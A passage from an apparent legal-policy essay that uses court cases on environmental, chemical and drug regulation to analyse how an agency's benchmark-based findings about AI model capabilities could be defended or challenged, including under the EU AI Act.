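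McGarity and Wagner call *Ohio* "arguably aberrational" because other courts had not insisted on local checks. In *Mision Industrial v. EPA* (1976), for example, the First Circuit let the EPA ignore the turbulence that hilly terrain causes. But the EPA had explained that this simplification made its predictions more cautious, whereas CRSTER's errors on the crucial 24-hour figure were in the direction of allowing too much pollution. This difference makes *Ohio* easier to defend than their label suggests.

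### A solid that the EPA treated as a gas

Methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI), an ingredient of polyurethane foam, is one of 189 hazardous air pollutants that Congress listed in 1990. The EPA had to decide which of them were dangerous even in small quantities. Factories that cut their emissions early could delay complying with stricter rules. They could also use extra cuts in one pollutant to offset another, but an extra cut in an ordinary pollutant counted only a tenth as much against a high-risk one.

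To compare the 189 pollutants, the EPA imagined a typical factory that emitted ten tons a year of a generic gas, at 20°C, from a single ten-meter chimney in average weather. Its model predicted a concentration of 5.02 micrograms per cubic meter at a certain distance, and the EPA used that figure for every pollutant. It generally classed a pollutant as high-risk if the figure was at least ten times the level that a person could breathe for 70 years without harm. For MDI, the EPA had estimated that level at 0.05 micrograms per cubic meter from a study of rats, so the predicted exposure was about 100 times the safe level. A more accurate prediction would have kept MDI off the high-risk list only if the original was about ten times too high.

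MDI is a solid at 20°C, and even at 37°C, and it hardly evaporates. It usually gets into the air as an aerosol, which is made up of fine suspended particles. A gas mixes with the air and drifts with it, but the manufacturers argued that MDI particles would settle quickly, so less of the chemical would reach people some distance away. The EPA agreed that MDI was a solid at 20°C, but replied that factories probably emitted it at higher temperatures, so it would spread like any other pollutant. The agency cited no evidence for this. In response to the aerosol argument, it said only that it still believed its method was appropriate.

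In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), the D.C. Circuit vacated the listing and said it would reject a predictive model that had "simply no rational relationship" to the known behavior of the chemical. The court gave the example of predicting that a fish will die in fresh water because you assume it came from the sea. That assumption is reasonable at first, but it would be foolish to keep it after learning that the fish came from a lake.

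This test is hard for a challenger to meet. The court said that a predictive model doesn't need accurate assumptions if its results are useful, and that the EPA didn't have to justify its method again for every chemical. The court therefore rejected one of the manufacturers' objections, that MDI leaks from many points around a factory instead of leaving by one chimney. The EPA admitted that treating leaks as chimney emissions generally raises the predicted concentration, but the manufacturers had produced no specific evidence that MDI was unusual in this respect.

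The EPA had also removed a safeguard. It had first proposed to list a pollutant only if at least one factory reported emitting more than ten tons of it a year. It dropped this "reality check" because small factories don't report their emissions, and then dismissed the manufacturers' evidence that no factory emitted that much MDI. The court said that the more inflexibly an agency applies a predictive model, the more closely judges will examine its response to specific evidence that the model fits poorly. By analogy, an agency that automatically restricts every AI model scoring above 50% should expect closer review than one that treats the score as one piece of evidence among several.

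The court also held that the health effect behind the EPA's 0.05 figure was too minor to justify the listing.

### Projections that were already too low

The EPA's mistake in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* was easier for a judge to see. The agency was setting 2007 caps on nitrogen oxides from power plants, based on how much fuel it expected the plants to burn. To project this, it took each plant's fuel use in 1995 or 1996, whichever was higher, and applied a growth rate. The rate came from what the D.C. Circuit (2001) called a widely used planning model for electricity companies, but the EPA had run the model for 2001 to 2010 and applied the results to 1996 to 2007. In Michigan and West Virginia, plants had already burned more fuel in 1998 than the EPA projected for 2007.

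The EPA answered that fuel use goes up and down, that plants could buy extra permits, and that the discrepancies would probably disappear across the region. The D.C. Circuit (2001) found these answers inadequate. Ordinary fluctuation doesn't explain why the figure would be lower nine years later, and regional averages don't help when each state has its own cap. The EPA had also used its projections for 1996 to 2001 to estimate the cost of the rule, but not to set the caps. The court accepted that this choice might have been sensible, but the EPA had never explained it, so the court sent the growth rates back to the agency.

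In 2002 the EPA said it would keep the same growth rates, and this time it explained them. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the EPA in *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). Fuel use in both states had fallen since 1998, and by 2001 Michigan's was 8.7% below the projection for 2007. The EPA had also found earlier periods when fuel use declined for several years. It said that adding more years to the predictive model would have forced it to simplify something else. The challengers raised new objections to the EPA's forecasts of electricity demand, but the court held that they should have raised them the first time.

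A developer who defeats a finding because the agency didn't explain it may therefore face the same finding again with better reasons. The EPA was also lucky, since fuel use fell after it made its projections. An agency that finds an AI model capable may not need much luck, because an unchanged model's scores tend to rise as scaffolds improve. Those rising scores can also undermine a finding that a model is incapable.

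### A shortcut that the court accepted

Some simplifications survive even when the agency admits to having a better method. To decide which states had to cut their emissions, the EPA needed to predict ozone levels in 2021 at monitoring stations in other states downwind. It would normally have simulated the chemistry of the air for that year, but it was working to a tight deadline after losing an earlier case. It had measurements for 2016 and a full simulation for 2023, so it drew a straight line between them:

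2021 ozone = 2016 ozone + 5/7 × (2023 ozone − 2016 ozone)

If a station measured 80 parts per billion of ozone in 2016 and the simulation gave 73 for 2023, a straight line between the two gives 75 for 2021. That estimate is wrong if ozone doesn't fall steadily, for example because several power plants close in 2022.

An industry association called the line a "mathematical and analytical shortcut" and presented data suggesting that it gave higher results than a full simulation. The D.C. Circuit still ruled for the EPA in *Midwest Ozone Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023). The agency had checked its projection in two other ways, one of which used power plants' past emissions and known changes to the plants, and got consistent results. The association also hadn't shown that a full simulation would have changed which states the rule covered.

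An agency might take a similar shortcut with token budgets. Suppose an AI model scores 40% with 10 million tokens and 60% with 40 million, and the agency wants its score at 20 million, which it considers a realistic budget for a criminal. A straight line between the two scores gives about 47%. But if each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, as it roughly did in AISI and Irregular's hacking tests, the score at 20 million is 50%, which is the threshold in the invented case. The choice of method would decide the outcome, so the agency couldn't rely on the argument that worked in *Midwest Ozone* and would do better to run the test at 20 million tokens.

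### Two estimates 3,000 times apart

In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit found the EPA's choice of risk estimate lawful despite a very large disagreement over the risk. The EPA had tightened emission limits for chemical plants, mainly because of ethylene oxide, a gas the plants use to make antifreeze and plastics. It estimated that the people most exposed to the plants' emissions faced four times the cancer risk it usually accepts. The manufacturers wanted the EPA to consider a predictive model from Texas's environmental agency, TCEQ, which put the risk from the gas about 3,000 times lower.

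The EPA relied on a federal study with about 17,000 data points on workers who had used the gas for sterilizing. The EPA fitted a line that rose steeply at low exposures and more gently at high ones, while TCEQ's line rose gently throughout. The slope at low exposures matters most because neighbors of a chemical plant breathe far less of the gas than the workers did. The EPA calculated how well several candidate lines fitted all the data, then compared those that fitted well by eye with averages for groups of workers to see which fitted best at low exposures. The manufacturers said this was "simply eyeballing" the data. The court answered that the EPA had used both the calculations and the visual comparison, as its scientific advisers had recommended.

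TCEQ's best evidence was its own comparison of the deaths from lymphoid cancer that the EPA's line predicted among the workers with the deaths that had occurred. TCEQ found that the EPA predicted far too many. The EPA replied that TCEQ had made too small a correction for the "healthy worker effect": people with jobs tend to be healthier than the general population, which includes people too ill to work. TCEQ had allowed for a difference of 15% to 16%, while the data indicated 22% to 28%. If the general population's death rate implies 100 deaths, a 15% correction lowers the expected number to 85 and a 25% correction to 75. If 75 is right, adding the gas's predicted effect to 85 overstates the total and makes the predicted effect look too large.

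TCEQ's *Final Brief of Amicus Curiae in Supp. of Petitioners* (2024) argued that the Texas agency's own peer-reviewed assessment predicted the risk accurately and that the EPA's reasons for rejecting it contradicted the evidence. The court acknowledged that TCEQ's predictive model "may have advantages", but it didn't have to decide which model was better. The EPA had reopened its decision to consider the Texas assessment and had answered every objection. The manufacturers' briefs did not address the EPA's figures for the healthy worker effect. In *Appalachian Power*, the EPA also faced real-world data that seemed to contradict its prediction, but it offered no comparable explanation.

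*DC Circuit rebuffs bid to block EPA chemical emissions crackdown* (King, 2024) reports that the manufacturers had argued that *Loper Bright* helped their case. It didn't, because they were disputing the EPA's science. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference to Agency* (2024) calls the decision a vivid illustration of this limit on *Loper Bright*.

An agency that wins such a case can still reverse its position later. The EPA has since proposed to rescind a later review of the risks from ethylene oxide. In its *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide*, Earthjustice objects that the agency hasn't properly explained why it now takes a different view of the risk figure it defended in *Huntsman*. A new administration could similarly reverse a finding about an AI model's capabilities that a court had upheld, though the agency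 would have to give reasons for the change.

### How well the pattern holds

McGarity and Wagner's survey found that courts accept simplifications and imperfect data if the agency explains them, and that a challenger who shows only that a predictive model could be more accurate usually loses. The survey ended in 2003, so the later decisions in *Midwest Ozone* and *Huntsman* are a modest test of these conclusions, and both fit. In an earlier *Appalachian Power* case, from 1998, the D.C. Circuit said that a challenger has to identify major factors whose omission makes the analysis suspect, not just list factors the agency left out.

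Modelers call the conditions that a predictive model was designed for its "application niche". The survey's best evidence that judges defer less outside that niche is a series of D.C. Circuit cases about a single laboratory test. The EPA used the test to predict what would seep out of waste in a town landfill:

| Case | Waste | Evidence that it went to such landfills | Result for the EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
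| *Edison Electric* (1993) | Mineral processing waste | None | Lost |
| *Columbia Falls* (1998) | Spent linings from aluminum smelting | None; it went to one special site with different chemistry | Lost |
| *Battery Recyclers* (2000) | Mineral processing waste | Eyewitness reports, with few details | Won |
| *Battery Recyclers* (2000) | Waste from old gasworks | None | Lost |

The laboratory test was the same in each case, and the outcome depended on whether the EPA could connect the test to what people did with the particular waste. The EPA didn't need much evidence to do so; the eyewitnesses in *Battery Recyclers* couldn't document what the waste contained or who had handled it.

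The pattern is probably less consistent than the survey makes it look, because McGarity and Wagner set aside several contrary decisions as outliers. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), for example, the Fifth Circuit overturned a ban on formaldehyde insulation partly because residents of two-thirds of the homes in the agency's sample had complained about the smell. McGarity and Wagner note that scholars have heavily criticized the decision and that the statute required stronger evidence than usual. But a developer or an agency could still come before a court that rules as the outliers did.

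Some scholars call the usual approach "super-deference", and McGarity and Wagner suggest that the Supreme Court encouraged it in *Baltimore Gas*. The D.C. Circuit often says it gives the EPA an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data. The phrase is a poor guide to who will win, since the court quoted it both in *Appalachian Power* in 2001, when the EPA lost over its growth rates, and in 2004, when the EPA won with the same rates. Deference seems to matter most once the agency has given a specific answer and only a dispute between experts remains, as in *Huntsman*.

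Wagner, Fisher and Pascual (2010), in *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation*, offer a possible reason for the inconsistency. They argue that policymakers treat predictive models as "answer machines" that produce facts, and that some reject the models altogether when they discover how many assumptions they contain. They cite a British dispute over crop spraying, in which a judge and the appeals court took very different approaches to the same risk assessment. Benchmark scores are easy to misread in the same way. A score of 65% looks like a measurement of how dangerous an AI model is, and a judge who first learns in court that the score depends on the number of attempts may go from trusting it too much to trusting it too little.

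### A general benchmark and one dangerous task

Suppose the agency's 40 practice networks imitate ordinary offices, and the agency uses the 65% score to find that the AI model could shut down a water treatment plant. Pumps and valves run on industrial controllers, which an office network doesn't have. If the developer said only that offices and water plants are different, the objection would resemble the manufacturers' complaint about leaks of MDI and would probably fail.

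The developer would do better to test the AI model on industrial controllers and submit the results before the agency decides. If the model failed 12 out of 12 such tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence, so the result wouldn't prove the model harmless. But it would be specific evidence that the benchmark fits the model poorly. An agency that replied only that it still considered its benchmark appropriate would be giving the same answer the EPA gave about MDI.

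The agency could defend the benchmark with results from other AI models it had tested on both offices and industrial controllers. If the models that did well on offices usually did well on controllers too, the office score would be reasonable evidence about water plants, though the agency would still need to explain the 12 failures. If they didn't, the agency, like the EPA in *Ohio*, would be relying on a method that had given poor results elsewhere and that it hadn't checked in the case at hand. It would be simpler for the agency to run its own tests on controllers.

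A direct check is harder in biology. A multiple-choice virology test measures knowledge, but a finding that an AI model could guide a novice through making a pathogen also depends on what the novice can do in a laboratory. Nobody can responsibly test that with a real pathogen. The agency could have novices attempt harmless procedures with and without the model's help, but this would take much longer than rerunning a hacking test. By analogy with *Midwest Ozone*, a court would probably tolerate the multiple-choice test if the agency was short of time, explained the gap between knowledge and laboratory skill, and had some other evidence supporting the finding.

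The purpose of the benchmark also matters. According to McGarity and Wagner, the EPA successfully defended a crude system for ranking polluted sites in *Eagle-Picher Industries v. EPA* (1985), partly because it used the ranking only for an initial sorting. An agency could likewise use a general benchmark to choose which AI models to examine more closely. It would have more trouble defending a ban based only on that score, even if it said it preferred to err on the side of caution. The court in the MDI case accepted that Congress preferred listing too many pollutants to listing too few, but it still required the EPA's assumptions to bear some relation to the chemical.

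## Findings built on extreme conditions: right whales and titanium dioxide

An agency that tests an AI model with ten tries per task, a specialist's scaffold and no safeguards may defend these conditions as cautious, because a real attacker might have the same advantages. Courts have reviewed similar caution outside AI. A US agency estimated right whale deaths by choosing pessimistic values where it lacked data. The European Commission classified titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen because of tumors in rats whose lungs were clogged with it. Both lost in court, for different reasons, and the decisions are the closest precedents for a claim that an agency over-elicited a model's capabilities.

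### From two whale deaths to 46

About 368 North Atlantic right whales remained when the D.C. Circuit decided *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). Many die tangled in fishing rope. The Fisheries Service licenses lobster fishing in federal waters, and the Endangered Species Act requires it to write a "biological opinion" on whether the fishery is likely to jeopardize a protected species.

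Between 2010 and 2018, the Service knew of two whales that had died from entanglements in the United States. It couldn't trace most entanglements to any country, and it believed that most dead whales sank or drifted away unseen. It therefore assigned half of the deaths of unknown origin and half of the undocumented deaths to US fisheries, and concluded that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 right whales a decade.

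Assigning half of the deaths of unknown origin to the United States can greatly change the estimate. In an invented example, searchers find 20 whales that died from entanglement, trace two deaths to American gear and eight to Canadian gear, and estimate that another 30 whales died unseen. That leaves 40 deaths of unknown origin. Assigning half of them to the United States gives a total of 22 American deaths. Assigning one in five, the American share of the traced deaths, gives a total of ten.

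The Service then projected the whale population over 50 years, using what it called worst-case values where the data were uncertain. It admitted that its results "very likely overestimate the likelihood of a declining population". It still found that the fishery would not jeopardize the whales, but only because it assumed a new conservation plan would cut entanglements in federal fisheries almost to zero by 2030. The plan's first stage required weaker ropes and banned fixed buoy lines from a large part of the Gulf of Maine between October and January. The Service expected this stage to cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years, and they sued.

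### Why the court wanted the likely outcome

The Service argued that the court should defer to it under *Baltimore Gas* because the statute didn't say how to handle uncertainty. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous panel, refused. While preparing its biological opinion, the Service had said that Congress required it to give the whales "the benefit of the doubt", relying on half a sentence in a 1979 congressional report. Ginsburg held that the report wasn't law. The Service had also taken the opposite view in 2019 and showed no awareness that it had changed its position.

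Ginsburg would have ruled against the Service even without those mistakes, because the Act requires that an action be "not likely" to jeopardize a species, and he read "likely" as more likely than not. Congress added the word in 1979, a year after the Supreme Court stopped work on a $100 million dam to save a small fish. He wrote that when Congress wants an agency to err on the side of caution, it says so, as in the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

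The Service could still make predictions. Ginsburg wrote that a scientifically defensible estimate would receive deference if the agency reached it without a presumption in favor of the whales. The law journal comment *Turning Tides* says the ruling prevents the Service from using predictive models to assess jeopardy, which seems too strong. But under Ginsburg's opinion, the Service would have to disregard outcomes to which nobody can attach even rough probabilities, because its own regulations counted only effects that were "reasonably certain to occur".

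Ginsburg's comparison of 46 deaths with two, which he called "a staggering departure", is less damaging than it sounds, because two counted only the deaths that had been traced to the United States. Nobody thought it was the true total. In the invented example above, even the less pessimistic method gives five times the documented number. His better evidence against the equal split was that most of the traced deaths, particularly in recent years, had happened in Canada, and that many whales had moved there.

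Pessimistic assumptions also compound. Suppose a prediction depends on four independent quantities, and for each one the agency picks a value so bad that the truth is that bad only one time in five. All four will be that bad together in about one case in 625. An evaluator who assumes that attackers have a large budget, an expert scaffold, unlimited retries and no safeguards to get around may be compounding assumptions in a similar way, although these advantages aren't independent, since an intelligence service might have them all.

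The Service finally argued that the error was harmless because its estimates were reasonable anyway. Ginsburg accepted that the equal split might survive review on its own. But the Service had announced that it would generally choose values implying higher risk, and the court couldn't tell which values the Service would have chosen without that policy. By the same reasoning, if the agency's records show that it resolved every doubt about the test in favor of the higher score, a developer might not need to prove which setting was wrong.

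The court vacated the biological opinion for the two fisheries but sent the fishing restrictions back to the Service without vacating them. Congress had protected the fisheries from liability by law until the end of 2028, and that protection was tied to the restrictions, so vacating them might have exposed the lobstermen to closure. The court also thought the Service might be able to justify the restrictions on other grounds. Similarly, a developer could get a capability finding vacated and still remain for a while under a restriction based on it.

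The Fourth Circuit's *Dow AgroSciences LLC v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2013) reached a similar result on simpler grounds. The Service's opinion had concluded that three pesticides would jeopardize protected salmon, partly by assuming that young fish would spend 96 hours in water with a lethal concentration of pesticide. That is a standard length for a laboratory test of toxicity in fish, but a stream carries pesticide away and fish can move. The court vacated the opinion because the Service had not explained or supported several critical assumptions, including this one. It did not hold that 96 hours was too long. A finding on AI capabilities would have the same weakness if the agency allowed a model ten tries because its testing software does so by default. The agency could fix this by giving a reason for the number.

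### Rats with overloaded lungs

Titanium dioxide makes paint, paper and toys white. In 2016 France's health and safety agency proposed that the European Union (EU) classify it as a carcinogen when inhaled. The following year, the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) supported the weaker classification of suspected carcinogen. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted this in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% of particles no wider than 10 micrometers.

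The main evidence was a 1995 study by Heinrich and colleagues, in which rats that inhaled very fine titanium dioxide for long periods developed lung tumors. Cells called macrophages normally swallow inhaled dust and carry it out of the lungs. If there is too much dust, the cells fill up and lose their mobility, so the dust accumulates and causes inflammation. Toxicologists call this lung overload. Kevin Driscoll, a toxicologist at Rutgers University, objects in *Review of Lung Particle Overload* (2022) that such tumors appear only in overloaded rats. Mice and hamsters don't get them, and studies of exposed workers have not found a significant increase in lung cancer.

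RAC answered that studies of workers would probably miss the effect even if it existed. It estimated, on cautious assumptions, that exposure at work might add 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points to a lifetime lung cancer risk of 5% to 7%. That is a fair reply, but it only explains why the human evidence might be negative, and the positive evidence still came from the rats.

RAC refused to rely on an earlier experiment in which rats developed tumors only at 250 milligrams of dust per cubic meter of air, because it considered that exposure excessive. Heinrich's rats breathed only 10 milligrams per cubic meter, but Driscoll points out that they needed about 500 days to clear half the dust from their lungs. International guidance advised against relying on exposures that raise this clearance time to around a year. RAC had declined to follow that guidance because the guidance didn't justify the limit.

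The amount of dust in the rats' lungs doesn't fully explain the tumors. In the earlier experiment, rats in the 50-milligram group had 124 milligrams of dust in their lungs and no tumors, while Heinrich's rats developed tumors with 39.2 milligrams. Heinrich's particles were much finer, and a US health agency found that the risk followed the particles' total surface area more closely than their mass. This gives the regulators some support, but fine carbon black also caused tumors in rats, so the chemical itself may have played little part.

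### How density changed the result

RAC judged the overload in Heinrich's study acceptable using a method that the toxicologist Paul Morrow had proposed in 1988. Morrow thought that the volume of dust inside the macrophages determined when they stopped working. They would begin to slow down when dust filled about 6% of their volume, and would stop clearing the lungs at about 60%. Experimenters usually weigh the dust, so they have to convert its mass into a volume:

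volume of dust = mass of dust / density

Suppose that 60% corresponds to 10 cubic millimeters of dust in the whole of a rat's lungs. Solid titanium dioxide has a density of about 4 milligrams per cubic millimeter, so 39.2 milligrams takes up 9.8 cubic millimeters, just below the point at which clearance should stop. But very fine particles clump together with gaps between them. If the gaps make up half of each clump, the density falls to 2 milligrams per cubic millimeter and the volume rises to 19.6 cubic millimeters, almost double the limit. The limit and the size of the gaps are invented, but they show how the same mass of dust can count as acceptable or badly overloaded depending on the density used.

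RAC used the density of single, unclumped particles. In November 2022 the General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the classification. The court found that RAC had ignored the tested particles' tendency to clump, which made its conclusion about the overload "implausible", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022). The Commission had relied on RAC, so it had made the same "manifest error of assessment".

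That phrase is the EU's usual standard for reviewing complex scientific decisions. It resembles arbitrary-and-capricious review, since judges ask whether the authority considered all the relevant facts and assessed them plausibly. In *The CJEU's Judgment on Classification of Titanium Dioxide* (2022), the lawyers Bartl and Escorneboueu say that the standard is usually very hard to meet. They say the argument first succeeded against a chemical classification in a case about coal tar pitch. The Commission had judged the pitch's danger to aquatic life by adding up its ingredients, without allowing for how little of it dissolves in water.

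The General Court's second reason was that the law allows a cancer classification only for a substance with the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, which the court read as a property the substance has "in and of itself". RAC itself had described the danger as not intrinsic "in a classical sense", because it depended on the size and quantity of the particles and arose only in overloaded lungs.

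### How far European judges may go

France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025, Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who gave the Court of Justice an independent opinion, advised it to overturn the ruling. *Titanium Dioxide* (2025), by Andromachi Kila of the law firm Fieldfisher, quotes her warning that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Ćapeta thought RAC had known about the clumping and chosen the standard density anyway. She admitted that RAC hadn't clearly explained why, but didn't think this proved it had overlooked anything. She would have allowed the judges to overturn the choice of density itself only if it was "scientifically impossible".

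On August 1, 2025, the Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself that the density was wrong, because that was a scientific question (*The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium*, 2025). But it upheld the annulment. According to Kila, it found nothing in RAC's opinion to show that the committee had taken the clumping into account when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty didn't excuse RAC from doing so.

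These two criticisms are hard to separate, because a judge who says that RAC should have considered clumping has already decided that clumping matters, which is partly a scientific judgment. But the difference affects the outcome, because an authority that used a wrong number has to change it, while one that failed to consider a relevant fact can consider it and may reach the same answer.

Weimer and Morvillo, in *Out of balance*, had criticized the General Court for acting as a "super-expert" and urged it to be more deferential. The 2025 ruling showed some of that deference, but the industry still won. A developer before an EU court should therefore argue that the Commission never considered how many tries a real attacker would get, rather than ask the judges to find that the correct number is one.

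### How a threshold's wording would decide the dispute

The cases suggest that a finding based on extreme conditions is fairly safe if the legal test is what could happen, and vulnerable if the test is what is likely or what is intrinsic to the thing tested. *Maine Lobstermen* is good authority for the point about likelihood. The authority for the point about intrinsic properties is weaker. The Court of Justice did not rule on the General Court's reading of that term because the density error was enough to decide the case, and Ćapeta thought the term should cover dangers that arise from a substance's form or use.

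The invented case shows how much the wording can matter. With a 10% chance of success on each try, ten tries per task gave the expected 26 successes in forty tasks. If each failure also has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm that shuts the attacker out, the chance of success on a task falls to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%, which is about seven tasks in forty.

| If the law covers a model that… | Most relevant evidence | Result at a threshold of half |
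|---|---|---|
| can break into a network | 26 of 40 with ten tries | Covered, narrowly |
| is likely to succeed when it attacks a network | Somewhere between 7 and 26, depending on alarms | Depends on evidence about real networks |
| has an intrinsic ability to break in | The same test with a weaker model | Uncertain |
| poses an unacceptable risk | The chance of success and the harm it would do | Mostly the agency's judgment |

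Under the second wording, the agency would have to estimate how many networks have alarms rather than assume that none do. If real networks divide into those with such alarms and those without, the average chance of success reaches half only when about 68% have none. An agency with survey evidence for that figure would probably win, even if the developer's experts preferred an estimate of 50%.

The law also needs to specify what must be "likely". A model might be unlikely to break into any particular hospital but almost certain to break into at least one if a thousand criminals try. A law about models "likely to cause a serious cyberattack" would let the agency count the combined risk from all those attempts. The developer would want the law to be based on the risk from a single attack.

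The third wording raises a problem that extra tries don't. In an overloaded lung, a high dose may cause tumors by a mechanism that doesn't operate at low doses. Some elicitation could similarly create the effect it is meant to measure. If the evaluator trains the model on hundreds of worked break-ins, the training may teach it the skill instead of revealing it. One check is to put a much weaker model through the same training and scaffold. If that model also passes, the result is better evidence about the set-up than about the original model, just as tumors from carbon black suggest that the rats were reacting to fine dust in general.

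The regulation that Commerce cited against Fable 5 uses the phrase "unacceptable risk". An agency can meet that standard much more easily than "likely", because even a small chance of a catastrophe may be unacceptable. The statute in the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic was similarly lenient, covering a risk that somebody "may" manipulate a product. Judges Katsas and Rao had both joined *Maine Lobstermen*, but they let the Pentagon act on its uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as needed. National security probably influenced them as well.

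A "likely" standard still allows some caution. In the *Benzene* case (1980), four Supreme Court justices said that the workplace safety agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. They added that it could use conservative assumptions about carcinogens if reputable scientific opinion supported them. An agency could defend a large token budget in the same way, with evidence that criminals already use that many tokens. A practice of choosing whichever setting gave the highest score would be harder to defend.

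### Contesting a classification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, including testing and incident reporting, on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will.

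Article 52 lets the company submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification to show that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the classification stands. The presumption is based on the model's training, so there is no government test for the company to call excessive. This reverses the usual positions in an elicitation dispute, because the company has to show what its model can't do, and the Commission can reply that the company's tests were too weak to be good evidence, as they would be if the low scores came from a single try in a simple scaffold.

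The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must then apply criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, such as benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model has access to and the number of users. A company could hardly object to every scaffold, because the Commission must consider tools. It could more plausibly object to results from further training, because the criteria include the tasks a model can do "without additional training", although they also include how easily the model learns new ones.

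The Act's definitions set a standard between "could" and "likely". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the Commission needs a fair comparison as well as a high score. A model tested in its best scaffold may seem to match rivals that others tested in a poor one. Systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, which probably covers an attacker who makes ten attempts, but perhaps not one with a government laboratory's private scaffold.

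A company that the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission can refuse it. A company might point out that newer models are far more capable than its own. It could not use this procedure merely to argue that the original test was unfair, since that reason isn't new.

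To make that argument, the company would have to ask the General Court to annul the designation. Bartl and Escorneboueu put the deadline for such actions at two months and ten days, so it would pass well before the first chance of reassessment. They also say that judgment takes 18 months on average and that the designation normally remains in force meanwhile. By the time the court ruled, the company might have stopped selling the model.

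No company appears to have challenged a systemic-risk classification in court. One may have disputed its classification without the public knowing, because companies send their arguments to the Commission with the notification and the Act protects confidential business information. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the main set of amendments to the Act as part of its "Digital Omnibus". The proposal mostly concerned delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems and left the procedure in Articles 51 and 52 unchanged.

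The nearest decided case concerns another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2025, the General Court rejected the clothing retailer Zalando's challenge to its designation as one of these platforms, in a judgment listed by the legal newsletter Avukati. Zalando argued that the Commission should count only the customers who saw goods from outside sellers, but Zalando couldn't separate them from its other customers, so the court let the Commission count everybody. An AI company that says only a few expert users could reproduce the Commission's test result should have usage data to prove it.

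## Drug regulation: proxy tests, failed replication and changed standards

Zalando lost because it had to prove a fact about its customers and couldn't. American drug law also puts the burden of proof on the company, which can't sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. In the air-pollution cases, the EPA imposed the limits and had to defend the predictions behind them. Doubt about a test therefore tends to weaken the agency's case in environmental law and the company's case in drug law.

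### How the burden of proof changes the argument

The drug statute requires a company to give the FDA "substantial evidence" that its drug is effective. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the claimed effect. Courts use the same phrase differently, for one of the standards by which they review agencies.

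A company seeking FDA approval has to persuade the agency that its drug works. If the FDA refuses, the company can go to court, but it then has to show that the refusal was unlawful or unreasonable.

Suppose the agency in the invented case had found 16 successes in 40 tasks, or 40%. The 95% interval runs from about 25% to 55%. If the agency must prove that the AI model succeeds at least half the time, it has failed. If the developer must prove that the model succeeds less than half the time, the developer has failed too. The same result leads to opposite outcomes, although neither side has found anything wrong with the test. The burden also changes the effect of most objections to a test:

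| Doubt about the test | If the agency must prove the model is capable | If the developer must prove it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The result is close to the threshold | The agency loses | The developer loses |
| Nobody tried a better scaffold | The agency can't count successes it never saw | The developer hasn't ruled them out |
| Some answers leaked | A high score means less | A low score means more, since the model failed even with help |
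| Two tests disagree | The agency has to explain why | The developer has to explain why |

Few AI laws put the burden of proof on the developer. The clearest exception is Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, which requires a company to rebut a presumption. The drug cases are therefore a better guide to a future licensing law than to a ban that an agency imposes on its own initiative.

A law could also split the burden of proof. In 2005 the FDA withdrew its approval of enrofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer sold for poultry, over concern that treated chickens were giving people infections that resisted related human medicines. The FDA's veterinary center had built a predictive model to estimate how many people were affected. The center first had to produce evidence that raised serious questions about safety, and Bayer then had to prove that the drug was safe. A predictive model is easier to defend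 under that arrangement than in *International Harvester*, where the EPA had to show that its method was reliable. An AI law could similarly treat a high benchmark score as enough to raise serious questions, which the developer would then have to answer.

### A jet-lag drug tested mostly without travel

Vanda Pharmaceuticals sells tasimelteon (Hetlioz) for a rare sleep disorder, and in 2018 it asked the FDA to approve the drug for jet lag. The D.C. Circuit's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025) describes three trials central to the application. Two took place in laboratories, where researchers shifted people's bedtimes instead of flying them across time zones. Vanda also ran a study with real transatlantic trips, but it had only 25 participants, according to pharmaphorum's *Court sides with Vanda over FDA's Hetlioz rejection*. Participants reported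 sleeping nearly three hours more over the three nights after a treated trip than after an untreated one.

The trials mainly measured how quickly people fell asleep and how well they slept during the first two-thirds of the night, using recordings of brain activity. Each trial found a statistically significant improvement. The next day, people rated how sleepy or alert they felt on two questionnaires, the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and the Visual Analog Scale.

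Vanda thus used a shifted bedtime as a proxy for a flight, and feeling sleepy as a proxy for functioning badly. The FDA objected mainly to the second proxy. Following the standard international manual of sleep disorders, it defined jet lag as disturbed sleep together with impairment the next day, such as poor functioning. It said that nobody had shown that the questionnaires measured impairment, and that the link "cannot be assumed".

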